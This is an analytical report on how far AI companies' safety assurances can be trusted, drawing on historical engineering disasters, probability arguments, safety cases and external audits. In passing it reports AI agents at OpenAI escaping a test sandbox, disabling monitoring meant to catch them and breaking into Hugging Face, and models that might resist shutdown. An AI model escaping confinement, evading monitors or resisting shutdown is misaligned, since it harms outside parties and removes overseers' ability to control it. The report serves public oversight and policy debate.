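Some of these assurances do. When an AI company says that safety comes first, or that its tests found no serious danger, it makes the same kind of claim that tobacco companies, Boeing and drug makers made. But the heads of several AI companies also tell the public that their technology might kill everyone, and none of the builders in the six cases said anything similar about theirs.

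How closely AI developers' assurances seem to match these cases depends on the choice of reference class, and every claim belongs to many classes. Suppose a developer states that its new model could not seriously help anyone make a biological weapon. This is a company's verdict on its own product, a report that tests found no danger, a claim about a technology only a few years old, and a judgment that no American regulator has to approve. The statement looks fairly dependable if it is grouped with new medicines, of which 1.4 percent left the market over safety, but worthless if it is grouped with the Shuttle managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

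Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. It obviously affects anyone who defines probability as a frequency, because a frequency is always a frequency within some class. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argued that rival accounts face versions of it as well, including the one that treats probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, an AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent on instinct still faces the problem, and another researcher with different precedents in mind could say 1 percent.

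*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues, more hopefully, that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, although they can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million drivers can use their accident records to check whether it grouped them well. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the worst outcome they warn about could happen only once.

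### The case for including them

AI developers judge the safety of their own products, lose ground to competitors if they find serious problems, and have little experience with the technology. The builders in most of the six cases were in much the same position.

Outsiders currently do little to correct for this. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK's AI Security Institute, says there are no universal standards for testing AI systems, unlike in aviation or even restaurants. Conrad Stosz used to lead the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government agency that tests models companies submit voluntarily. He points out that the companies want to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, and are not asking for more oversight from that agency.

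The money at stake is also very large. Anthropic registered in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. David Hsu, a business professor quoted there, said Anthropic wanted investors to fund a race towards AI that acts more independently, even though the company admits safety might not keep up.

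Drug companies and airliner makers also judge their own products under commercial pressure, and most of their reassurances have held, so these traits don't place AI developers among the builders whose reassurances failed. Drug companies and airliner makers do, however, face a regulator that can refuse approval. Inexperience is a better reason for worry, since new rockets fail far more often than mature ones. The most dependable reassurances have been about technologies with long service records, many identical units and visible failures.

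AI developers score unevenly on these. They replace their models within months, so no single model builds up a long record. A popular model runs as a vast number of identical copies, which helps its makers find common faults but also means that a rare flaw is present in every copy. People notice when a chatbot gives a wrong answer, but they could easily miss a model subtly spoiling the research it was supposed to help with.

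### Yudkowsky and Soares on self-deception

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that anyone who builds a superhuman AI with present methods will kill everybody. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they ask why people would build something that would kill them too. One of their answers is that scientists have often deceived themselves about dangers close at hand. Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he called safe. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who doubted that cigarettes caused lung cancer, smoked and died of colon cancer.

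Yudkowsky and Soares suggest only that smoking may have killed Fisher. They say long-term smokers get colon cancer 39 percent more often than non-smokers. If smoking causes the whole difference, it accounts for about 28 of every 100 colon cancers in such smokers, so something else probably caused Fisher's. Fisher was not a builder, and neither was their other example, Isaac Newton, who made himself ill with mercury while practising alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares also picked people who came to harm, but Midgley's case alone is enough to answer their question.

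Yudkowsky and Soares find the heads of AI companies more puzzling than Midgley, because many of these executives admit the danger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. He added that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything would go fine. Yudkowsky and Soares read this as a reassurance, and think the true risk is far higher.

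Yudkowsky and Soares argue in part that a profession can get used to a terrible risk. They give the example of anaesthetists, who lost between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 for more than two decades. Anaesthetists thought this was a good record because surgery killed more, and then cut the rate about a hundredfold after adopting simple monitoring standards. Bridge engineers, they write, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and Amodei's lower figure is 10,000 times that. They also compare Amodei to a contractor who has never built a bridge and says there is at most a 20 percent chance of running into trouble. They think people give figures like that when they can't deny a risk but don't want to alarm anyone. They also argue that the people who took the danger most seriously never founded AI companies, so the founders were selected for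 optimism.

*We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, another supplement to their book, calls Amodei's range "ridiculously optimistic". It notes that NASA now accepts at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a launch, and that those crews are volunteers.

These comparisons show that a 10 to 25 percent risk is far more than other engineers would tolerate, but not that the estimate is too low. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that guesses like these can err in either direction. The selection argument also applies to critics, since people who think the danger is overwhelming are the most likely to write books about it. If the survey by Grace and colleagues is a guide, Amodei is more worried than most of his field, because the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5 percent.

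The historical cases don't help much either. The Shuttle managers were wrong by a factor of about 1,500, which was possible only because they had claimed a tiny risk. An estimate of 25 percent can be too low by a factor of four at most. Whether it is too low depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's technical argument that people would have to control a superhuman AI correctly on the first attempt, which no record of past reassurances can settle. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the people who predict disaster offer no standard argument that others could answer. They wrote this for the website of their own AI company, Mechanize, so they also have a stake in the dispute.

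### Builders who warn

Amodei is not unusual. The table combines estimates reported by Yudkowsky and Soares with those in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

| Who | Role | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Evan Hubinger | Leads alignment research at Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
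| Shane Legg | Co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Jan Leike | Formerly led OpenAI's Superalignment team | 10–90% | Catastrophe as serious as extinction |
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI | Up to 20% | Extinction or a similar catastrophe |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Former Google researcher | 10–20% | Human extinction |

Averaging these estimates would be misleading because they describe different events over different periods. None of them comes from a calculation like Rasmussen's for reactors. Legg and Leike gave ranges so wide that they mostly reflect ignorance.

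In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a joint one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. By September he and OpenAI's Sam Altman were saying that the most advanced models needed regulation and independent testing before release, and OpenAI representatives said they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development.

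AI companies talk a lot about the worst risk of their technology, which is evidence against expecting them to hide it as cigarette makers did. At Anthropic, the head of an alignment team says publicly that there is still no plan for keeping a superhuman AI under control, and the chief executive publishes long essays on the danger.

Anthropic's share filing is weaker evidence of candour than Amodei's essays, which were voluntary. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist being shut down. But the law requires companies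 to disclose their risks, long lists are common, and a company that leaves something out can expect its shareholders to sue.

A builder can also warn about AI in general while offering reassurance about their own company. Anthropic's founders told investors in the same filing that they had started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". A builder who announces a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe and keeps building is telling the public that the risk is acceptable, or at least that building is better than leaving the work to somebody else. That is a safety reassurance by this report's definition, even though it comes with a warning.

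### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think the warnings serve the companies' own interests. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote in 2023 that the signers of the extinction statement were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", as quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. A company that calls its product dangerous is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement".

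By 2026 the critics had more specific complaints. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors before selling shares. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, such as the military use of AI to kill people. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, objects that Amodei wants the companies to police themselves, with an exemption from competition law so that they can agree to slow down. She compares this to Meta, which set up its own oversight schemes from about 2018 while, as jury trials later revealed, it was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

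The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024) that if fear of extinction helped technology companies, their leaders would be spreading it, and most of them do the opposite. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven. Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules, which seems unlikely if they were using fear to get regulated. An employee at one leading AI company told Lovely, after many private conversations, that the founders' concern was usually genuine.

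Lovely's argument is stronger against the idea of an industry-wide plot than against suspicion of a particular company. Nvidia profits whoever wins, whereas a newer company that sells itself as the careful one may gain from making customers worry about the others. Sam Altman is the hardest case. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2023, when the company was growing fast, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct, and in 2026, with a share sale expected, he was warning again. He could have been adjusting his message to his company's needs, or he could have grown calmer and then changed his mind after his own company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

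The companies' replies don't settle the question. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had paused training of its most advanced models. Pausing costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But Khan and Stosz both worry about who would do the checking, and a sincere company could still prefer to choose its own auditors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, fears the worst outcomes but still thinks the companies' recent talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" public pressure for action.

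People can believe a warning and also profit from it. AI companies' self-interest is more likely to show in the remedy they propose than in the danger they describe, and their remedy is also what most closely resembles the tobacco case. The sponsors of the Frank Statement denied that cigarettes were harmful, and AI companies say their technology could be catastrophic, but both offered to organise the investigation themselves.

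### An ordinary complex system?

Kroll and colleagues, one of whom works at Google Research, also conclude that AI belongs with past disasters, but for different reasons than Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that old lessons about safety apply to AI, however new it is. In their view, safety is a property of a whole system, including its managers, schedules and users, and an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. A model's good results on safety tests are therefore weak evidence that the product is safe in use.

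Kroll and colleagues match several old failures to habits they see in AI companies. Chernobyl followed years of pressure to build reactors quickly, and AI companies describe themselves as running a race. Silicon Valley Bank's own stress test showed that rising interest rates would hurt it. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model, and collapsed about two and a half years later after selling bonds at a loss. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a cyclist, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car had also failed to recognise the cyclist. Kroll and colleagues expect people to be blamed in a similar way when a company sells an AI tool and relies on "a human in the loop" to catch its mistakes. Boeing officials relied on people in much the same way when they told pilots that a trained crew was part of the system.

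This is persuasive as a list of ways to fail, but most of the evidence comes from disasters, and plenty of rushed projects have ended well. Kroll and colleagues do include one success, the teams that keep large internet companies' services running. These teams agree with managers beforehand how much failure is tolerable, and can delay a launch when a service exceeds the limit. Kroll and colleagues think this works mainly because the teams got company leaders to commit in advance to protecting a reputation for reliability, even under pressure to release products quickly. Where safety conflicts with both the short-term and long-term interests of a company, they expect that only outside pressure, such as regulation, will make it keep its commitments.

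They also refuse to discuss "existential risk" because they think speculation about future machines distracts from the harm that real systems are doing to people now. This refusal does not follow from the rest of their argument. If AI is an ordinary complex system, it can have extraordinary accidents, as reactors have. TEPCO's staff had also calculated an event that nobody had seen at that site. But they based their calculation on recorded earthquakes, and there is no similar record on which to base forecasts about superhuman AI.

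The break-ins of July 2026 fit both views. Kroll and colleagues could point to an organisation that weakened its models' safeguards, trusted a sandbox and missed the alarms. People who fear superhuman AI could point to software that escaped its confinement and attacked a company unconnected to the test. The two sides disagree about whether people will be able to learn from the next failure. Kroll and colleagues want companies to expect failures and rehearse them, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious failure of a superhuman AI would be the last.

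### Why airlines stopped advertising safety

*What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this practice in the 1980s, when hijackers and bombers were threatening transatlantic flights, and advertised its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. Glen Winn, an aviation security expert, says that the bombing finally persuaded the industry to stop using the word "safe".

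Gioino thinks Anthropic is making the airlines' old mistake on a larger scale. One of its television advertisements opened on a burning house, then showed rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman said he had thought it was satire. Gioino links such messages to polls in which most Americans say that AI is advancing too fast. Amodei disagrees and says the distrust exists because the industry has not yet delivered the benefits it promised. The polls measure distrust but not its cause, so they don't show which explanation is right.

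If Gioino is right, warnings drive away ordinary customers, which counts against the idea that they are merely marketing. But she also thinks they appeal to engineers, investors and corporate buyers, and Amodei has said that Anthropic's emphasis on safety reassures corporate buyers. Warnings could therefore still bring in money from these groups.

The airlines' silence about safety in their advertisements did passengers little harm, because governments investigated accidents and published the findings. Flying became very safe while the companies said almost nothing about safety, so how much a company talks about safety or danger is a poor guide to how safe its product is. If an AI company stayed as quiet today, the public would know less, because AI has no equivalent of the accident investigators.

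### Claim by claim

Sorting AI companies into trustworthy and untrustworthy ones would hide most of this, because a single company makes several kinds of claim. Anthropic alone has made at least four of the kinds below.

| What AI developers claim | Closest precedent | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is our highest priority | The Frank Statement, which called health "paramount" | No court has found that the AI companies lied |
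| We will pause or spend more if safety requires it | Cigarette and gasoline makers' promises to stop selling a harmful product | Anthropic withdrew its pledge openly |
| Dangerous tests stay inside the sandbox | Backup generators at Fukushima | A flood does not try different ways in |
| This model is below our danger threshold | New medicines, and Boeing's rating of its MCAS software | No American regulator has to accept the rating |
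| The risk of sabotage by our models is very low | NASA managers' estimate for the Shuttle | Anthropic published its reasoning |
| Our cars crash less than human drivers | Airliners | Far fewer miles so far |
| The risk of catastrophe is large, but we should build | None close | |

The claim about sandboxes has an important similarity to Fukushima: in both cases, the hazard disabled safeguards. At Fukushima, a single flood knocked out nearly all the generators that were supposed to back each other up. At OpenAI, agents were able to switch off some of the monitoring that was supposed to catch them. But engineers who design against floods and metal fatigue can assume that the hazard will not respond to the defences, whereas an AI agent that meets a barrier may try another route. Computer security, where defenders expect attackers to adapt, may therefore be a better comparison for this claim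 than any of the six disasters.

Yudkowsky and Soares know of only one earlier group of builders who seriously feared killing everyone, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb. Some of them worried the explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of those scientists, decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than 3 in a million, even if that meant the Nazis got the bomb first. The physicists understood the reactions well enough that they could then calculate that the atmosphere would not ignite. Amodei's lowest estimate of the risk from AI is about 33,000 times Compton's limit, and nobody yet knows how to do the same kind of calculation for a superhuman AI. Anthropic's closest equivalent to such a limit was its pledge to pause, which it dropped in February 2026.

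## How much weight does a builder's reassurance deserve?

A builder's reassurance deserves weight only if the builder would probably not have given it for a dangerous product. Builders of dangerous products often give reassurances too, because they believe them or have something to sell, and their word then adds little evidence of safety.

### What a reassurance adds

Suppose companies launch 1,000 products, of which 100 are unsafe. The builders publicly vouch for 98 percent of the safe products and 90 percent of the unsafe ones. An independent laboratory tests every product and passes 90 percent of the safe ones and 20 percent of the unsafe ones.

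| What the public learns about a product | Safe products | Unsafe products | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| The builder vouches for it | 882 | 90 | 9.3% |
| The builder declines to vouch for it | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| It passes the independent test | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| It fails the independent test | 90 | 80 | 47% |

The builder's word barely lowers the chance of danger, because builders vouch for unsafe products almost as often as for safe ones. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. For the claim that a product is safe, the builder's word has a ratio of 98 to 90, or about 1.09, while a pass in the test has a ratio of 90 to 20, or 4.5. Each product starts with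 odds of 9 to 1 in favour of safety, and a pass raises them to 40.5 to 1, which is a 2.4 percent chance of danger.

A refusal to reassure is much more informative, because builders of unsafe products in this example refuse five times as often as builders of safe ones. Thiokol's engineers refused to reassure NASA the night before the *Challenger* launch. In 2025, Anthropic admitted that it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections. That admission was probably more useful to the public than a routine statement that a model is below some threshold.

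If the threat of heavy fines meant that only 30 percent of builders of unsafe products still vouched for them, a builder's reassurance would lower the chance of danger to 3.3 percent. Repeated attempts can weaken the evidence from an independent test. If builders could take the test three times and publish only a pass, about half of the unsafe products would get through, and a published pass would leave a 5 percent chance of danger instead of 2.4 percent.

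The 10 percent starting figure also matters. For medicines or rockets, measured failure rates can provide that figure, but nobody has such a record for frontier AI models.

### A tiny risk and the argument behind it

A builder who gives a number may seem to offer better evidence than one who just says "safe". But Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk has to allow for a mistake:

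risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a builder claims a risk of 1 in 100,000, as the Shuttle managers did, but the argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The total risk is then about 11 in 100,000, of which about 10 in 100,000 comes from the possible flaw. If the builder revised the claim to 1 in a million, the total would fall only to about 10 in 100,000.

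Error rates in other fields are a rough guide to how often such arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time, even though they know that lives depend on their arithmetic. A safety analysis may be checked much more or much less than a prescription.

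Even physicists working on nuclear weapons have made serious mistakes. In March 1954 the American nuclear test Castle Bravo released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked how one ingredient, lithium-7, would react. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

A later dispute concerned fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. The main reassurance was that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, yet the Moon and stars are still here. One American collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety analysis. Nobody can observe their own planet after it has been destroyed, so observers would find their planet intact even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which supported the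 experts' conclusion even though the experts had missed the gap.

Physicists were even more confident that the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was safe. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup> of a black-hole disaster. The physics may well justify that number, but the chance of a mistake in the physics is far larger.

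Uncertainty could make the risk lower as well as higher, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. A harder problem is choosing what risk to assume if the builder's argument is flawed. The example above used 1 in 100, but someone who thought the product would be harmless even without the argument could choose a much smaller number and end up close to the builder's estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that this figure is the hardest to estimate.

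They also answer the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they argue, not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the *Challenger* decision with AI, answers a similar objection, that anyone could block anything by claiming a tiny chance of enormous harm. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The correction also matters much less for such figures, since a 1 percent chance of error could raise an estimate of 10 percent to 10.9 percent at most. It matters most for claims of very low risk, such as Anthropic's rating of the danger that its models will sabotage its work.

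A second, independent argument strengthens a reassurance far more than a more confident estimate does. If each of two arguments has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example drops to about 1.1 in 100,000. The Geneva analysis of black holes combined three arguments in this way. But if the arguments share a hidden assumption that turns out to be wrong, they will fail together, as the backup generators at Fukushima did.

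### What makes a reassurance worth more

Certain conditions make a false reassurance harder to give, or a flaw in it easier to find:

- The builder has tested the failure that people fear. NASA launched *Challenger* with its joints at 31°F, having never flown them below 53°F.
- Outsiders can examine the evidence. R. J. Reynolds left much of its data on cancer-causing compounds unpublished.
- False claims are expensive. Judge Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had deceived the public, but could not order the huge payments the government wanted.
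- Employees can object without punishment, and decision-makers hear them. Two of the officials responsible for launching *Challenger* never learned of the Thiokol engineers' objections.
- Independent investigators study incidents and publish what they find, as they did after two Comet airliners broke up in 1954.

Meeting one of these conditions on paper may achieve little. The Federal Aviation Administration's inspectors had excellent access to the 737 MAX, but they were Boeing employees to whom the agency had delegated certification work.

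### The Nimrod safety case

In some industries, builders must set out all their reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A good one lets readers look for the flawed step that Ord and colleagues warn about, though a bad one can hide it.

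On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a very hot pipe, a danger that design changes had introduced over decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before.

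Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated the loss in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, and deliberately did not tell the ministry how many remained. The ministry's team then rated that hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have found the danger and prevented the loss.

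*Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's estimate that the document took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Its producers had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. NASA's managers reasoned the same way from their 24 successful flights. People who have already decided that an aircraft is safe will probably write a reassuring document whether or not it is, so the document's likelihood ratio is close to 1 however long it is.

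Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, listed a dozen common faults in military safety cases in a speech to engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Many safety cases were long and repetitive, partly to justify the consultants' invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was good. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew that its safety case existed.

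Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and renamed "Risk Cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He also wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write them, with a major role for the crews and mechanics. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a statement from that December.

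His advice to write the safety case in-house is hard to apply to AI. The air force could take over the job from the manufacturer because it operated the aircraft and its own people would die in a crash. An AI developer usually both builds and runs the model, so an in-house safety case would still be written by the builder.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only finished AI models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it does such work. But the point about timing is sound, since OpenAI's agents broke out during a test inside the company.

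The evaluators also could not always publish freely. The nonprofit evaluator METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Readers therefore could not tell whether a damning report would have been published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

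On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for independent evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees now have desks at the company and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings on risks and incidents. It can remove only passages in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far. The evaluators cannot see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, in general, the design of the models.

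Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable for its decisions even when it can't publish the evidence behind them, because some of that evidence would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. Banks get whole teams of examiners, he told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*), and six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR's main power is to publish.

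OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that the company could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Both reviews test for the feared failure much more directly than questioning a finished model does.

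OpenAI's publishing terms are tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. He thinks the fourth agreement, with the research company Goodfire, looks like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

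Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators will hear less from the people most likely to know about a problem.

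### Promised audits and required audits

The White House accord of September 2026 encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It is voluntary, and CNBC reports that companies have not yet settled who pays the evaluators, how much the evaluators can see and whom they report to. The public can learn very little from a signature alone, because a careless company could sign as easily as a careful one. Audit results could be more informative, if the company did not pick an undemanding auditor.

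Illinois is due to require audits of AI developers from 2028, which should make it harder for a company to avoid scrutiny by declining to take part. How much the audits reveal will depend on what the auditors can see and publish. OpenAI has also asked for national rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company was pushing for mandatory safety requirements based on what a model can do.

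*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a serious audit, in which auditors would check a company's claims against non-public evidence, including training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release. Their conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, and a serious incident would trigger a new review.

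The proposal grades audits on four levels, by how much the auditors must trust the company. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2 the auditors get more access and rely less on the company's statements, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon. At level 4 the auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. So even a good audit today could miss the kind of concealment that BAE Systems practised.

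To stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The threat of losing accreditation might have worried an adviser that signed off reports it had not read. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from more auditing. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could become a "checkbox exercise".

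### Safety cases for AI

OpenAI has called for safety cases that cover the training of frontier models, and it expects outside assessments to complement its own. It had already applied a similar principle in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Safety cases would make this routine by requiring an argument that training is safe before it starts.

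Evidence strong enough to support a safety case is hard to find. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new model on long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI could have cited the old tests in a safety case in good faith and still been wrong.

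Karnofsky (2024) points out in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that no one yet had case studies or statistics for the worst dangers, such as an AI system that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. He thought mature methods could take decades to develop, so companies should adopt rough rules early and revise them often. This is a reasonable way to learn, but a company can't promise the public much based on rules it expects to replace. The best kind of safety case for this approach would be Haddon-Cave's "Risk Case", in which a company would state openly which dangers remain uncontrolled.

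### Rivals as reviewers

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, to improve safety at its plants. The accident had hurt every nuclear company, since public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, proposes something similar for AI. He thinks one AI company's mistake could likewise hurt the others, which gives each a selfish reason to check the rest.

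Under his proposal, companies would evaluate each other's models before release, share safety information and report incidents. Independent auditors would check compliance. Elon Musk has suggested peer review of advanced models, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

Competitors understand the technology and have some reason to expose a rival's mistakes. But they share an interest in looking safe to the public and in keeping smaller companies out. Bhardwaj accepts that self-regulation can become a cartel or a publicity exercise, and argues that it works only with transparency and a government ready to enforce the rules. When the nuclear industry created INPO, it already had a regulator that could shut a plant down, whereas AI companies would start without one.

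The table compares the schemes on the conditions that make a reassurance worth more.

| Scheme | Tests the feared failure | Outside access | Penalties for false claims | Protected dissent | Investigated incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Partly | Yes, with limits | No | Partly: staff may share information with METR | Yes |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Partly | Narrower | No | In dispute | Partly |
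| White House accord's auditors | Left open | Promised | No | Left open | Left open |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Too early to say | Required | Too early to say | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Only if the evidence does | Only if outsiders can read them | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI auditing proposal | Yes | Yes | For auditors | Partly: confidential access to staff would help | Yes |
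| Peer review modelled on INPO | Yes | Rivals and auditors | Only with government backing | Not covered | Yes |

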